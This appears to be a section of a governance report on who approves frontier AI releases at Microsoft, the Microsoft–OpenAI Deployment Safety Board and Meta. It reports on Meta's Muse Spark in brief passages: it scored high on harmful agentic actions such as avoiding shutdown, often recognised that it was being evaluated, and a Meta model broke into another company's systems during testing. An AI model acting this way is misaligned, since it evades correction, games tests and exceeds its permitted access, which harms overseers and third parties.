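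The champions sit inside the product groups whose work they help to check, so they are useful for spotting problems early. But they presumably depend on those groups for pay and promotion, which leaves them poorly placed to stop a launch. Sarah Bird runs a separate team of engineers, researchers, linguists and policy specialists, according to EIN Presswire's *Responsible AI at Scale*, a press release for a podcast. The release doesn't say whether her team can block anything.

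Microsoft AI does much of its own safety work. After releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1 in late 2025, the division built a safety testing platform and used it for the launch of MAI-Image-2. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the division trains its reasoning model to be safe on the same infrastructure and in the same process it uses to make the model more capable. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the division also drafted its own 37-page code of conduct to guide model development from 2027.

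As with Drummond in the Corvane example, the executives' independence from Suleyman matters much less if their evidence comes mainly from his staff. The main check on this is Microsoft's central testing, including by its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025 across all of the company's AI technology. How much of its effort went into Microsoft AI's models is not public.

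### The central pre-release review

Most of Microsoft's AI releases go through a different process from the one in the framework. Microsoft calls it a central pre-release oversight process that checks whether teams have dealt with the risks. An employee who wants to release something answers a few factual questions, and an internal tool uses the answers to assign a risk category and a list of requirements. Experts in governance and responsible AI then advise the team.

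The first judgement therefore rests on answers from people who want to launch. Microsoft says it added quality controls to this step in the past year, which suggests it knew the answers could be wrong.

A release also gets a Sensitive Uses review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria concern how people will use a system. A general-purpose model that could help design a pathogen would meet the injury criterion only if reviewers read "foreseeable misuse" broadly.

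Microsoft reports that from July 2025 to June 2026 it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about 30% of them involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases in that period. In May 2023 Microsoft reported about 600 such cases since 2019, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900.

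Smith and Scott clearly can't be deciding these cases themselves, because there are nearly seven reviews a day, including weekends. Most of the cases concern features in products such as Copilot and have little to do with frontier models. The figures are evidence that Microsoft has a working, well-practiced review process, but they don't bear on the executive approval clause.

Microsoft also uses weaker language here, describing reviewers who guide, assess and verify without saying that they can refuse a release. It does ban some uses outright, which it calls restricted, when it deploys other firms' applications. Microsoft breaks the Sensitive Uses cases down by subject and customer type, but doesn't say how many ended in a refusal, a delay or a major change, which would be more useful to outsiders than the figures it does publish.

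### Looking for a recorded approval

MAI-Thinking-1 is the Microsoft model most likely to have a recorded approval. Microsoft AI offered this reasoning model to selected customers in June 2026 and released it in public preview in August. Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained the model from scratch, without using other companies' models as teachers, so the model counts as the "first party" development that the framework governs.

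Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, the public description that accompanies the model, does not name an approver or give a risk level or any result from the framework. The entries for training time, supported languages, acceptable use policy and public data summary all read "The provider has not supplied this information." For safety tests, the card refers to the technical paper.

The framework doesn't require Microsoft to publish an approver's name. The missing risk level is more puzzling, because Microsoft does promise to share a model's risk classification publicly. Perhaps the laws don't cover the model, the benchmark screening found no frontier capabilities, or Microsoft published the level somewhere other than the card. In either of the first two cases, the executives would not have had to approve MAI-Thinking-1.

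The transparency report's case study on the two image generators describes their tests and filters. Assessment teams reviewed the results at every release checkpoint, and MAI-Image-2 was judged to have a low risk profile. The case study doesn't name who made that judgment or who approved the release.

There is no record of a release being refused under this process. The closest example is a decision to sacrifice some quality for safety in MAI-Image-1, but the people working on the model made that decision themselves. They found that it sometimes drew children nobody had asked for (for example, in a picture of people on a trampoline), and tightened a filter even though this would block some harmless images.

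Microsoft has also released several products in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, went to a limited programme in March 2026 and became generally available in June. The cybersecurity model that Microsoft announced in November went first to a small group of customers. The fifth step is to look for changes to a launch, and these qualify, but there is no sign that product leaders opposed them. Companies often release software gradually for commercial reasons.

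The entry for the executive approval clause is therefore "no known use". This may reflect the models Microsoft has built so far. Microsoft AI describes MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with models of similar size, which is a more modest claim than saying it leads the field.

That excuse may not last. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft is working on a general-purpose frontier model. Microsoft claims that its new cybersecurity model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. One benchmark chosen by Microsoft doesn't establish a high cyber risk, but it is a good reason to ask for the model's rating. Microsoft is also licensing its model weights to customers who want to adapt them, so it may not be able to rely on server-side filters.

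### Counting the reporting steps

The count depends on who really decides. As president, Smith presumably reports to Satya Nadella, the chief executive.

| If the decision-maker is | Steps | Line ends at | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Smith | 1 | Nadella | Whether he is one of the executive officers |
| Kevin Scott | 0 or 1 | Scott himself or Nadella | Whether he answers for shipping models |
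| Natasha Crampton, as a delegate | Probably 2 | Nadella | Whom she reports to |
| A delegate inside Microsoft AI | 0 or more | Suleyman | Whether Microsoft would allow it |

The most likely answer is zero or one, assuming Smith and Scott hold the power. If they decide jointly and either can refuse, Smith's veto would be the valuable one, because he has the least to do with selling models. If Scott can approve alone, Smith's distance from the product side doesn't help.

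Crampton would be two steps from Nadella, but that higher count would not make her a stronger check, because the executive officers could revoke her delegated authority after one unwelcome decision. A delegate inside Microsoft AI would be much worse, since Suleyman could then influence both the recommendation and the decision on it. Such a delegation seems unlikely given Microsoft's compliance staff, but the framework doesn't rule it out.

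There is little public information on who can remove the decision-makers, set their pay or overrule them, though Nadella can presumably do all three for Smith and Scott. Under its own terms, the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and auditors could at least check whether the right people approved a model. The board committee gets what Microsoft calls "visibility into progress", which is much less than a vote on releases or a say in whether the executive officers keep their jobs.

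Smith would fit the European code's description of a senior monitor from outside the business. The public version of Microsoft's framework doesn't establish whether he holds that role, but the full version, which Microsoft must give the AI Office as a signatory to the code, may do so.

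## The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's approval clause does not cover most of the models it gets from OpenAI. The two companies reviewed those models together through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In principle, each company could have used the board to stop the other from releasing something dangerous, but the little that is known of the board's history includes no clear case of either doing so.

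### What the companies disclosed

The fullest official description of the board is a few short paragraphs in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, which Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's copy is dated 26 October 2023, and the document appears to be either company's first public explanation of what the board did. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any regulation required such a review.

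The board reviewed models that crossed capability thresholds the two companies had jointly defined. The review came before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Their methods included attacking the model themselves and, where they thought it appropriate, using outside evaluators. By October 2023 several frontier models had gone through this process, including GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing's chatbot.

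Microsoft then did its own safety review of the model inside the finished product, where engineers could add safeguards and measure their effect. The joint board was therefore not the last safety check on Microsoft's products.

| Question | What the companies have made public |
|---|---|
| What was it for? | Safety and alignment review before release |
| When did it start? | Processes date from 2021 |
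| Who sat on it? | No names, titles or numbers |
| Which releases went to it? | Those that met joint capability thresholds, which remain private |
| Could it refuse a release? | Unclear; Microsoft wrote of "review" |
| What if the two sides disagreed? | Nothing |

Microsoft's 2023 description of the joint board uses "review" and never "approve", so it doesn't by itself give the board sign-off. But Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said in June 2024 that a predecessor to the board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release, and OpenAI's directors seem to have thought that some releases needed the joint board's approval. The joint board probably did have sign-off in practice, but outsiders can't check whether a launch without its approval broke any agreement between the companies.

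Shaw's reference to a predecessor seems to conflict with Microsoft's 2023 document, which dates the board's processes to 2021 and includes GPT-4 among the models that went through them. The companies may have renamed or reorganised the board and kept its procedures. Neither has explained the discrepancy, so it is unclear which body approved GPT-4 for Bing.

The five-step examination can't go past its second step without the members' names. It would matter a great deal whether Microsoft's seats went to Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, or to the executives who ran Bing. In the same document, Microsoft mentions its Responsible AI Council as a place where leaders confront difficult questions, but it doesn't connect the council to the board.

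The missing rule on disagreements is the biggest gap. A board drawn from two companies can easily split, and its value then depends on whether one company's objection can stop a release. The only reported disagreement suggests that it can't. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft that an early version of its model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers in Bing. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023. This is a press report, and it is unclear whether the warning went through the board.

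### The India test

The board's best-documented failure came before most people had heard of Bing's chatbot. Microsoft tested the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, publicly in India in November 2022, and its behaviour was already drawing complaints, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Semafor pointed out in February 2023 that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the test or what it learned from it.

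That month Microsoft released a preview of the chatbot more widely. It behaved so strangely in long conversations that the company limited them to five turns. In mid-March Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported. The confirmation covered the period since early February, but not the model that had run in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised that question in June 2024. He had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In a New York Times article by Roose (2024), he made three claims about the India test:

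- Some OpenAI employees believed that it used a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.
- Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval beforehand.
- The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more broadly.

Kokotajlo gave his name, which makes his account more valuable than an anonymous one, but he had at least part of it second-hand.

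Microsoft first denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, in a response from Shaw that appears in the NZ Herald's version of the article. After publication, Shaw said Microsoft had done "more research" and found that Bing ran a "small flight", a trial on a limited number of users, that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

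Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest evidence about the board, because the company had already denied the story and had strong reason to stand by its denial. It establishes that an unreleased OpenAI model reached the public in India without prior review, but not how many people used it, who at Microsoft allowed it, or when the later approval came. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing is consistent with that later approval, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it in those terms.

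Microsoft could have argued that a small trial was not a "first release" and so didn't need the board's approval, but it apparently didn't. The board's later approval also suggests that the companies thought the tests fell within its remit. Approval after a test can at most allow the company to carry on, because it comes too late to protect the people who took part.

Microsoft's first denial may be as revealing as the test, because the company needed research in 2024 to find out whether it had shown an unreleased frontier model to the public in 2022. Either it had kept poor records of the trial, or the people who answered the press didn't consult them. Microsoft's 2023 account of how it had managed Bing's risks described rounds of attack testing before a "limited release preview" but did not mention India.

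OpenAI's own directors also did not know about the India test. The main account is Keach Hagey's 2025 reconstruction in the Wall Street Journal. Windows Central's summary, *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, and that an independent director heard about it from an employee afterwards.

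The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that the breach was not trivial, because material from the experiment entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. That is speculation, but he is right that a company can't fully take back a public test.

### Disputes over GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

Two other disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about the board's decisions. Both contributed to the mistrust that led OpenAI's directors to fire him in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

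In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account. Helen Toner, a director and AI safety researcher, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

Toner had already discussed this period in general terms on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright to the directors (Fortune, 2024). She also accused him of giving them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

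Elon Musk sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, testified by video that Altman had claimed three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the Deployment Safety Board when only one had, Courthouse News reported.

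McCauley's testimony closely matches Hagey's account, although McCauley refers to variants of ChatGPT and Hagey to enhancements to GPT-4. Neither establishes that the joint board rejected the other two, and McCauley's version suggests that the board hadn't yet reviewed them, so it would be a mistake to count this as the board refusing a release.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about whether the model needed review at all. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said no review was needed. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had collected evidence of this and other alleged deceptions, much of it screenshots from Murati's Slack channel.

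Jurors watched Murati's recorded deposition in the second week of the trial. She said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The model was presumably GPT-4 Turbo, since the rest of the story matches.

McCauley testified about the same episode. According to a news report reposted on Sarkari Forms, she said Altman's claim about the legal department concerned GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India. This account probably merges two events, because the India test took place about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. It is therefore not reliable evidence of a second unapproved trial in India.

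The witnesses' interests also matter. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman and had reason to defend that decision. Murati has since founded her own AI company. Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that Musk could benefit from hindering a competitor to xAI. But Murati supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him, so she was not simply an opponent.

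| Event | Company statement | Sworn testimony, 2026 | Named recollection | Press reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India test, November 2022 | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it, June 2024 | McCauley, in a report that seems garbled | Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Wall Street Journal, 2025 |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | None known | McCauley | Toner, in general terms, May 2024 | Wall Street Journal, 2025 |
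| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | None known | Murati and McCauley | None known | Wall Street Journal, 2025 |

The India test is the only one of the three that a company has confirmed. The evidence for the other two is several accounts that agree, but most come from the same small group of people. The joint board's records of what it received and approved would probably settle both, but neither company has published them.

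GPT-4 Turbo quite possibly did not need a review. If the thresholds measured capability, a new version of a model that the board had already examined might reasonably have fallen below them. Even thezvi, who thinks that Altman deserved to be fired, says that skipping the board was "not crazy" and objects instead to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion. But according to Murati, Altman was the one telling colleagues that the model didn't need review, and he was chief executive of the company that wanted to release it.

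### Whether the board still exists

Public sources don't show whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. The last dated mentions are in trial coverage from spring 2026, and the testimony was about events in 2022 and 2023. The Particle.news summary describes the board in the present tense as a group that evaluates risky releases, but this is probably a journalist's explanation of the name.

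OpenAI's current *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's act and the European code, does not mention the board or Microsoft. OpenAI relies on its internal Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a model's risk. Material changes to the framework go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI lists the people who may propose changes, including its head of preparedness, general counsel and chief compliance officer, and none represents a partner company.

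This is moderate evidence that the joint board no longer has a formal role in OpenAI's releases. It isn't conclusive, because a company has no obvious reason to describe a contract with a partner in a document meant for regulators. OpenAI also refers readers to its separate Preparedness Framework for details on how it approves deployments.

The companies' commercial agreements don't resolve it either. In their joint announcement of 28 October 2025, they said Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and have rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032, with unspecified "safety guardrails" for any models that came after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. They did not mention the Deployment Safety Board. They also haven't made clear whether their revised 2026 terms give Microsoft any say in OpenAI's releases, or OpenAI any say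 in how Microsoft uses the models.

If the board has lapsed, an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells would go through OpenAI's internal process and then Microsoft's review, with no body acting for both companies.

### What a second company adds

Microsoft and OpenAI both make money when OpenAI releases a model, and Microsoft also gains from its shares in OpenAI. The joint board resembles a committee made up of Brook, who heads models in the Corvane example, and his counterpart at a firm that resells those models. Even if both companies had sent safety officers, those officers would ultimately have reported to the two chief executives, Altman and Nadella.

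Two approvers with a stake in the release can still be better than one, depending on the voting rule. Suppose that each company would wrongly approve 80% of dangerous releases, and that their mistakes were unrelated. Then 64% of dangerous releases would get through if both companies had to approve, and 96% if one approval were enough, compared with 80% for a single approver. In practice their mistakes would be related, because both companies would see much the same test results and feel much the same pressure to launch, so the figure when both must approve would be closer to 80%. Outsiders cannot tell whether the board made releases safer or less safe without knowing its rule for disagreements.

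The strongest argument for the board is that the companies' interests sometimes differed, and a partner is most likely to be cautious about the other company's product. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing, whose success mattered less to OpenAI than to Microsoft and whose embarrassing answers could damage OpenAI's reputation. Microsoft had less reason to object to OpenAI's model releases because it shared in the proceeds. Bing's chatbot also competed with ChatGPT, so some objections would have been commercial, and either company could have dismissed a genuine safety warning as rivalry.

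A joint board also creates records that more than one company can see. Toner found out that the board had approved one enhancement rather than three, presumably because somebody could check. These records help only after someone becomes suspicious.

Adding an outside member with a vote would have made the board more independent than adding a second company did. Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a similar idea in their October 2025 agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, a decision that affects their commercial rights. They have not announced a comparable panel to decide whether a model is safe to release.

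OpenAI moved some power to its own directors instead. In December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return, it said they could hold back a model even if its executives considered it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). Formally, this is a better check than the joint board, because the directors can also dismiss the chief executive. But thezvi thinks Altman now effectively controls the company and that the directors' power over him means little in practice. The directors also need to know about a release in time to stop it, and in the India case they reportedly found out from an employee.

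No voting rule on the joint board could have stopped the India test, because Bing ran it without asking the board first. Preventing the test would have required a technical lock that kept Microsoft from showing the model to the public until the board agreed. Such a lock would have been hard to enforce against Microsoft, because OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure computers.

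## Meta's chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk

Under Meta's framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk approve the company's frontier models. These job titles make them easier to identify than Microsoft's "Executive Officers". The chief AI officer also runs the laboratory that builds the models, and the director works for him.

Meta adopted this arrangement in April 2026 and launched several Muse models under it that spring and summer, but it may already have changed. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced the company's most capable models so far and referred to a newer "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Readers who want to know who decides now can check whether that framework still names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk.

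### From a leadership team to two job titles

In its first framework, released in February 2025, Meta (2025) left the release decision to "a leadership team", which could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta didn't specify who sat on the team, how many members had to agree, or whether any came from outside the AI business. It added in a footnote that "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final assessment of a model's uplift, but it is unclear whether these were the same people.

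Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that text on 7 April 2026. The change log describes the two officers as "responsible decision-makers". Meta also revised the rules they apply.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates the risk | "Senior-level decision-makers" | The chief AI officer and the director |
| Who approves release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director in one passage, the chief AI officer in another |
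| Main standard for severe risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Critical rating | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High rating | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |

A threat scenario is a specific way mass harm could happen, such as a small group with little training producing a known biological weapon. A model can contribute substantially to a scenario without being essential to it, so more models should now reach the higher ratings.

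The new labels for those ratings sound much softer, but the conditions behind them changed less. In 2025 Meta also planned to reduce a high risk to moderate, after which it could presumably have released the model. In both versions, work on a critical model may go ahead only with adequate safeguards. The main difference is that in 2025 Meta's staff were to stop and investigate by default, while in 2026 they may continue if somebody judges the safeguards good enough, so more depends on who makes that judgement.

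Unlike Microsoft, Meta defines deployment, and its definition covers use by its own staff, trials on a small share of users, access for vetted outsiders, release in Meta's products and publication of the weights. The approval rule therefore appears to apply before employees start using a model, although Meta says some requirements don't apply to every kind of deployment.

It is less clear who decides whether a model is "frontier". A model qualifies if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or if it is "reasonably likely" to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones elsewhere. Meta doesn't name anyone to make the second judgement. Under the framework, neither officer has to approve a model that doesn't qualify.

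### Whose approval a release needs

Two sections of the framework differ on who signs off on a model. Under section 2.1.3, the chief AI officer "or" the director decides whether to request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Under section 2.3, the director is responsible for carrying out risk assessments and the related deployments, but only "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer" for deployment.

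This probably means that the director can send a model back for more work but only the chief AI officer can release it. Section 2.1.3 refers the reader to section 2.3 for more information, and a company would not normally let a subordinate launch its flagship product against the wishes of the executive in charge. The wording could also mean that either officer can approve a release, with section 2.3 describing only the usual process.

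| Reading | Director objects, chief AI officer wants to release | Chief AI officer objects, director wants to release |
|---|---|---|
| Either can approve | Meta can release the model | The director could approve it, against the boss's wishes |
| The chief AI officer must approve | Meta can release the model | Meta holds the model |
| Both must approve (not in the text) | Meta holds the model | Meta holds the model |

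The two readings differ only when the director is more eager to release a model than the chief AI officer, which is the less worrying case. Under both, the director's agreement isn't required, so Meta could release a model over the director's objection without breaking its framework, and therefore without breaking the part of California's act that requires companies to follow their frameworks.

The director has a stronger position earlier in the process. Before engineers add safeguards, the chief AI officer "and" the director assign the risk rating, which determines the protections Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. Taken literally, this wording means that if the director refused to agree that a model was only a moderate risk, the model would have no rating and Meta would have no proper way to release it. The framework has no rule for breaking such a tie, but the director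 works under the chief AI officer, so in practice the disagreement probably wouldn't last long.

The director is also responsible for the public reports on each model's risks. A director who objects could try to record the disagreement in them, though the chief AI officer also supervises that work.

### Alexandr Wang and an unnamed director

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created the post of chief AI officer in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he gathered the company's AI businesses and projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and appointed Alexandr Wang as the first chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. According to Calcalist, Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined to lead work on AI products and applied research with Wang.

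Wang's laboratory built Muse Spark, the first of the new models, and Meta put it into its Meta AI chatbot. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the launch. Wang therefore had a strong interest in releasing a model that he also had the power to hold back.

He was still chief AI officer when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). That is the latest release for which his title is confirmed. He may well have approved later releases too, but under the second step their entries should read "not confirmed".

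Meta's framework and reports refer to a director of alignment and risk without naming the person. The reports list Summer Yue as the contact for questions in April, Nathaniel Li and Yue in June, and Li alone in July. Either could be the director, or the post could have passed from one to the other, but being a contact does not establish that someone holds the post. This report therefore lists the director as "unnamed" throughout.

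The director's reporting line is much clearer than the director's name. According to the framework, the chief AI officer supervises the director. Wang presumably reports to Zuckerberg, who appointed him. Wang's step count is zero because he both approves the models and is responsible for building them. The director's is one, because the director reports to Wang.

The position of Meta's director of alignment and risk is close to that of Drummond, Corvane's safety officer, who in April worked for Brook, the head of models. The two jobs involve the same kind of work, but Drummond at least had sign-off, whereas at Meta the director's boss makes the final decision.

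### What the chief AI officer controls

As the director's supervisor, Wang presumably has a large say in the director's pay and career prospects. He also controls the director's budget, because the framework makes him responsible for ensuring that the director has enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work.

That promise is better than nothing, since safety teams often compete with model builders for computing power, and an employee could cite it when asking for more. But it sets no minimum, and Wang decides both whether the resources are sufficient and how much to spend on the models the director's staff are supposed to test.

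The testers work in his organisation as well. The laboratory's own preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team helped write Meta's reports on Muse models. Meta keeps some of the tests away from the people who train the models, so that they can't train a model to pass them. This protects the results from one kind of distortion, but the testers and the trainers still work under the same executive.

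Meta also sets numerical limits that leave the two officers less room for judgement. If a model solves 75% of the simple hacking puzzles in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and holds the deployment until it has completed harder tests. In one example for biological weapons, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when users try typical tricks to get around its refusals.

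Outsiders can compare these limits with published scores. Muse Spark refused 98% of the BioTIER questions, far above the minimum. On a test of whether AI agents take harmful actions, for instance to avoid being shut down, it scored 47.7%, just under Meta's example ceiling of 50%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%.

Meta adopted that ceiling on 7 April and launched Muse Spark the next day. Meta calls the figure illustrative and applies it only to models that have reached certain capabilities. The two officers confirm each update to the framework, so they have a say in the limits as well as in the releases. There is no evidence that anyone chose the figure to suit the model, but having an outside body set it would have removed that suspicion.

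### Checks from outside the laboratory

Meta says it follows a "Lines of Defense" model but doesn't assign the two officers to a line. In Schuett's version, Wang would belong to the first line. The director does second-line work while belonging to the first line.

The framework mentions three checks beyond the two officers. One is a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company, which has to show that risks are "sufficiently mitigated" and verify that the safeguards are in place. Only this check necessarily happens before a launch. The framework doesn't specify who runs the review or whether the reviewers can refuse a launch that Wang has approved. If they can, his approval isn't final, and Meta's arrangement is considerably better than the two job titles suggest.

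Meta also has an internal governance team that periodically reviews how the company manages risk and oversees product teams' compliance with the rules. Periodic reviews can expose a pattern of careless approvals, but they are less useful for a decision that has to be right the first time. Meta promises the team enough access and resources but doesn't disclose whom it reports to, so it is unclear whether the team is independent of Wang.

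The last check is the board of directors, which oversees "product and regulatory compliance" but does not vote on individual models. Zuckerberg chairs the board and controls a majority of shareholder votes, so its members are poorly placed to overrule him. The independent board committee he agreed to under the White House accord could strengthen this check, depending on who sits on it.

Meta's procedure for reporting problems has a more obvious flaw. In April 2026 the company was still developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework and serious dangers to the public. Reports may be confidential or anonymous, and Meta promises to protect employees who make them in good faith. All reports eventually go to the internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director.

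An employee who believes that Wang approved a model improperly would therefore send the complaint to Wang. Anonymity helps, but in a small team the details may identify the employee. The internal governance function is the only recipient that might be independent of him. California's rule on quarterly reports to directors helps, but Meta could easily have gone further by sending complaints about either officer straight to the board and keeping both out of the process.

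### What Meta disclosed about each release

Meta promised to publish a report on each frontier release, including the "internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) presented these reports as the way to show that the company was following the framework. With each release, the reports gave less information about who decided.

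Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the fullest account. It describes the chief AI officer and the director as "key decision-makers" for the model's risk ratings. They worked with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff, and the process ended in "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations". This confirms that Meta used the two roles soon after creating them. But the report doesn't attribute approval of the deployment to either officer, so it leaves unclear which reading of the framework Meta follows.

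In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covered a version that reasons for longer and uses several AI agents at once. This time Meta referred to oversight by "key decision-makers such as" the two officers, wording that could include others. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, mentions only "oversight and decision-making processes" and does not identify the decision-makers.

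| Model | Date in 2026 | Risk before safeguards | Decision-makers Meta identified | Chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | High (chemical and biological) | Both officers, for the ratings | Wang |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June | High (chemical and biological) | "Such as" both officers | Wang |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | High (chemical and biological); high not ruled out (cyber) | None | Wang |
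| Muse Wonder | 12 October | High not ruled out (chemical and biological) | Full report promised "soon" | Not confirmed |

Meta most needed to identify a decision-maker for the July release. Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking than the original, scoring 92.9% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, up from 65.4%. Meta also opened it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The July report builds on the April one, so its explanation may be shorter only to avoid repetition, but it still falls short of what Meta promised in its framework.

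For all four models, Meta concluded that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this conclusion for Muse Wonder. Meta rated the original Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons, so it had to add refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse before releasing the model widely. It had already switched on chemical and biological safeguards when it tried early versions on a small share of users. This is evidence that the ratings change the product, though there is no sign that they changed a launch date or that anyone in Wang's laboratory resisted them.

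One judgement in the April report shows how much can depend on the people doing the rating. Meta thought Muse Spark might also pose a high risk of helping well-resourced experts develop new kinds of biological weapon, but put off the full assessment until a future deployment required it, because the model was available only through Meta's own products. In July Meta gave outside developers access, and the summary in that month's report still rates only the risks from known or less sophisticated weapons.

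The other concerned the reliability of the tests. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark was more likely than any model it had examined before to recognise that it was being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get a better rating than it deserves. Meta's staff investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. That may be correct, and Meta deserves credit for publishing it, but the people who decided that Apollo's warning didn't need to delay the launch worked for Wang.

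### A delay, a break-in and the launch review

The most promising evidence of a decision against a launch comes from Zuckerberg. In September 2026, he cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He had an interest in describing the delay as a safety decision because it supported his case for letting each company set its own pace.

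How to interpret the delay depends on who ordered it. If the director asked for it and Wang gave way, the director has influence that the framework doesn't guarantee. If Wang ordered it himself, that would be good evidence that the head of the laboratory can put safety ahead of a launch. If Zuckerberg made the decision, he, rather than either officer, may be the one who actually approves important models. Zuckerberg's remark doesn't establish who decided, so the entry under the fifth step should be "one reported delay, decision-maker unknown".

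A Meta model broke into another company's systems during testing, according to a disclosure in August 2026. The approval rule doesn't cover that stage. Meta's definition of development includes evaluating a model before deployment, and neither officer has to approve each test, so requiring their approval for release does little to protect other companies from a break-in during testing.

In this case, it is easier to tell who was responsible than who gave approval. The framework puts the chief AI officer in charge of the "entire evaluation and mitigation process" and makes the director responsible for carrying it out. If the test was part of that process, both officers were responsible for it, and they would also have received any internal complaint about it. Meta promises to update a model's report after a major incident. An updated report with a revised cyber rating would be a good sign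 that the process works even when the managers who run it are at fault.

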